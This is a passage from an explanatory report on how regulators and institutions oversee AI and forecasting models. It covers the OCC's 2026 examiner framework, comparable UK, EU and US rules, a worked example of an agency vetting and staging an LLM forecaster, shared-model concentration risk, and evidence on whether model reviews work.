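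The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, promised a joint request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The agencies do not appear to have published it by the end of November. In a separate request about technology examinations, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has asked how examiners can tell controlled experiments from unsafe adoption, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

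#### The November framework for examiners

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for examining banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence. The framework has 16 components, including permitted use, human control, vendors, testing and independent challenge.

The main principle is that controls should depend on the consequences of a failure, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework has four illustrative risk tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions are in the top tier, "Critical", and AI-assisted underwriting is one tier below.

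A single validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose vendors update them, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains. Examiners may also look at whether the people overseeing a system have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene.

Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) says that the OCC's framework creates no new requirements and mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do. It may still have a considerable effect, since banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. The framework doesn't require banks to add up their AI risks, so a bank could examine five tools separately and never notice that they all use the same language model.

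State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that in September the state regulators' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers.

### Rules outside American banking

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has its own statement on model risk, SS1/23, in effect since May 2024. Articles 9 to 15 of the EU's AI Act set legal duties for "high-risk" systems. The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025. The US Defense Department made "governable" one of its five principles for AI in 2020.

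| Rules | If the system fails | Human oversight | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS1/23 | Adjust, restrict or stop using a model that performs badly | A senior manager responsible for the whole framework; independent validation | List of models; documents that an outside expert could follow |
| EU AI Act | Manage risks throughout the system's life; make it resilient to errors, for example with backups | People able to override the output and stop the system | Technical documents; automatic logs |
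| M-25-21 | Test before use, monitor, and stop high-impact uses that don't meet the minimum practices | Trained operators and a suitable fail-safe; a way for people to appeal | Impact assessment; inventory of AI uses |
| "Governable" | Detect and avoid unintended consequences | People able to disengage or switch off the system | None under this principle; another covers traceability |

SS1/23 comes closest to the American guidance but is stricter in some ways. Banks should consider applying parts of it even to complex fixed rules that materially affect decisions. The EU law is the only one of the four that requires a system to be able to log its operation automatically, and the only one that mentions automation bias. Users must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for a lender that learns only after a year whether a borrower has defaulted, though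 financial law may require the lender to keep its logs longer.

The EU's duties for high-risk AI don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as consumer credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

#### Forecasts that escape

Many forecasts with serious consequences fall outside all of these rules. SS1/23 covers only UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The EU list includes credit scores for individuals but not for companies, and it exempts fraud detection. Software like Epic's sepsis model would probably count as high-risk in Europe because it would be a medical device.

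The EU list does not include weather and flood forecasts, though it might cover a system that controls part of a water supply as a safety component. M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, so it does not apply to a county that uses a child-protection score. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which might exempt much of an earthquake warning system. None of the four covers the UN's relief funds or the Bank of England's own inflation forecasts.

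Whether a rule covers a forecasting system usually depends on the kind of institution or the legal category of the decision. A rejected application for a $2,000 loan can therefore come with more legal protection than a flood forecast for two million people. Institutions that no rule covers will have to ask the same questions on their own initiative.

### An agency considers buying an LLM forecaster

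Suppose a national emergency agency wants to predict when ports and border crossings will close so that it can move food beforehand. A vendor offers a forecaster built on another company's language model. The agency has to find out six things.

| What the agency needs | Evidence that would settle it | What the vendor may be unable to supply |
|---|---|---|
| To test the system on its own questions | Forecasts on new questions, scored against its analysts' forecasts | A fair test on past events, because the model may know the outcomes |
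| To learn of model changes | A contract with a notice period, and a history of past changes | Notice of changes made by the company that owns the language model |
| To stop the system | A drill in which staff switch it off and check that nothing still uses its forecasts | Knowledge of where the agency has copied the forecasts |
| To replace it | A week of work using only the fallback | A replacement that doesn't use the same language model |
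| To reconstruct a past forecast | A complete record of five forecasts chosen by the agency | Hidden instructions, or a model that no longer exists |
| To name who answers for it | A named official with written authority to stop the system | Anyone who can take over the agency's public responsibility |

#### How long the test takes

The agency could compare the system's squared error on each question with its analysts' error. If the average difference is d and the differences have a standard deviation of s, the number of questions needed is roughly

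n ≈ (2.8 × s / d)²

with the same limits on false alarms and missed changes as in the earlier formula for drift alarms. If s is 0.2 and the system is better by 0.03, the agency needs about 350 questions. At 30 a month, that takes nearly a year. An advantage of 0.06 would take only about 87 questions, or three months. The real test would take longer, because some questions would concern the same dock strike.

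The company that owns the language model may well replace it during a year-long test, and the results would then apply to a system the agency can no longer buy. Test results are useful only while the tested version, or something very like it, stays in use, so the agency needs notice of changes almost as much as it needs accuracy.

The vendor can't promise to give notice of changes it isn't told about. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests contract terms on material changes, downstream AI providers, incident reports and audits. To detect unannounced changes, the agency can also rerun a fixed set of 50 old questions every day, as the flood service did with its old cases.

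#### Stopping and replacing it

Staff may keep acting on a system's forecasts after it has been switched off. If someone copied Monday's 80% forecast into a planning spreadsheet, staff may still be sending trucks on Wednesday, after the agency has shut the system down. A shutdown drill should therefore continue until someone has found every copy. American regulators have been asking banks how they can shut down autonomous systems and whether they can audit the systems' decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

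To be able to replace its forecasting system, the agency needs to own its questions, forecasts and outcomes, or a new vendor will have to start without them. It also needs analysts who still make some forecasts themselves. A second vendor that rents the same language model would help if the first vendor went bankrupt, but not if the model became unavailable.

#### Who answers for it

The vendor's contract will probably limit its liability, perhaps to the fees the agency has paid. That limit may be acceptable for a software fault, but the contract won't settle who explains to parliament why food arrived late. The named official should have the power to stop the system without the vendor's consent, and enough time to monitor its performance.

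An institution also has to be able to trace a mistake to the people it affected. Under the OCC framework, a bank may need to identify everyone harmed by an AI error, assess how each person was harmed and have someone independent check that it has remedied the harm. The agency could do the same for towns that received no food, as long as it had kept a record of which forecasts led to which deliveries.

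#### What the answers should change

The agency shouldn't buy a system it can't switch off. If it can't get notice of model changes, it could still use the forecasts as advice, provided it runs the daily test and its analysts have other sources. If the vendor won't reveal its instructions to the model, the agency can save every question and answer, but it can't find out why a forecast went wrong. It could accept that limit when choosing which port to telephone first, but not when deciding which town receives food.

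A large agency can refuse to sign a contract until it gets better terms, but a small bank or county often can't, because the vendor can easily do without its business. US bank regulators have proposed new guidance on third-party risk and in November extended the comment period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

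### From shadow running to automatic action

The agency could adopt the system in stages, beginning with shadow running, then letting analysts use the forecasts as advice, and finally allowing a few automatic actions. Before anyone has staked a reputation on the project, the agency should write down what would make it move forward or back a stage.

| Stage | What the system may do | Move forward when | Move back when |
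|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Make forecasts that nobody acts on | It beats the analysts on about 350 questions, and the stop drill works | It does worse than the analysts, in which case the agency ends the trial |
| Advice | Send forecasts to analysts, who decide | Analysts catch most planted errors, and decisions improve | The model changes without notice, or analysts stop checking |
| Limited automatic action | Reserve up to $50,000 of trucks, which staff can cancel within two days | No further stage without a new review | An essential input fails, or an action exceeds its limits |

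Success at one stage is only partial evidence that a system will succeed at the next. Shadow running tests the forecasts, but not whether analysts will trust them too much. The advice stage tests both, but it doesn't show what happens when the software acts on its own overnight.

The limits on the last stage should depend on how much an action can cost and whether staff can reverse it. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists both among the factors examiners may consider. The agency needs these limits even if the system has a good record, because there may be too few port closures to show how it handles the worst ones. For example, limiting the system to ten reservations a month means the agency can lose at most $500,000 a month on trucks it didn't need.

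Moving back should require much less evidence than moving forward. Suppose a week of relying on analysts alone costs an extra $20,000, while a week with a faulty system costs an average of $500,000. Going back is cheaper whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 20,000 ÷ 500,000, or 4%. An unexplained jump in the daily test would therefore be enough for the agency to go back without waiting for proof of a fault. If the jump turns out to be harmless, the system can return to use a few days later.

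The agency also needs an end date for each stage. Otherwise, a pilot can become normal practice without ever meeting the criteria.

### When everyone buys the same model

A bank can do all of this well and still add to a danger it can't see. Suppose ten banks each use their own model, each with an 8% chance of missing a coming recession. A vendor then offers a model with a 5% chance, so every bank has good reason to switch.

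If the banks' own models fail independently, the chance that at least five of them miss the recession together is about 1 in 1,700. If all ten banks use the vendor's model, the chance is 1 in 20, and a miss would mean that all ten had lent too much at the same time. The banks' own models would share some data and assumptions, so the first figure is too low, but the shared model still concentrates the risk. None of the ten reviews would show this, because each bank, considered alone, has become safer.

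The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, warned in April 2025 that a weakness in a few widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those that firms named. The survey covered many kinds of AI, so it doesn't show how many firms share a forecasting model.

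By October 2026, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, people familiar with the central banks' thinking told Reuters. The central banks were concerned that AI could disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected. A recovery plan helps a bank after a failure but does not make its forecasts less similar to its competitors'.

Supervisors could ask every bank which underlying model each important forecast depends on, then count how many banks rely on each model. They could also run the same recession scenario through several banks' systems and see whether they all make the same mistake. Forcing banks to use different models would be harder to justify, since some would have to use a worse one. An easier precaution is for each bank to keep its own independent fallback, because if ten banks all switched to the same fallback,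 they would again depend on a single system.

### Formality or protection?

Critics have good evidence that a model review can fail to prevent harm. In early 2012, less than a year after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large trading portfolio. According to the bank's task force, staff ran the model by copying data between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. This made the portfolio look less risky. The bank lost about $6 billion on the portfolio, though the model was only one of the causes.

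Following guidance can also become routine. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require small banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some banks or examiners thought it did. An annual review of a model that hasn't changed may take time away from reviewing one that has. Green's objection to human oversight also applies to these reviews, since an agency can cite its review in its defense when a bad system does harm.

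The clearest evidence on the other side, within forecasting, comes from ECMWF. Its testing before its 2026 upgrade led it to retrain its own AI model before users relied on it. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model only after hospitals had adopted it, but their results gave hospitals reason to check the model on their own patients.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) also provides some statistical evidence from banking. It compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of the supervisors' time, with similar banks elsewhere. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and were less volatile, without growing more slowly or earning less. The study covers supervision in general, so it can't show how much model reviews contributed.

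In the reviews that worked, ECMWF and the Michigan researchers ran the models on data that could prove them wrong, whereas JPMorgan's reviewers relied heavily on tests from the unit that wanted the model. ECMWF also had the power to act on its results. Politicians now dispute whether American examiners have enough power to do the same. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise a bank formally, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

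An institution can check whether its reviews work by counting how often they restrict, change or stop a system. Suppose its team reviews 60 models a year, about 5% of models have a serious fault, and the team catches half of those faults. The chance of three years with no findings is then 0.975¹⁸⁰, or about 1%. If the team has found nothing in that time, either the models are unusually good or the reviews aren't working. To find out which, the institution can give the team an old model with a known fault.
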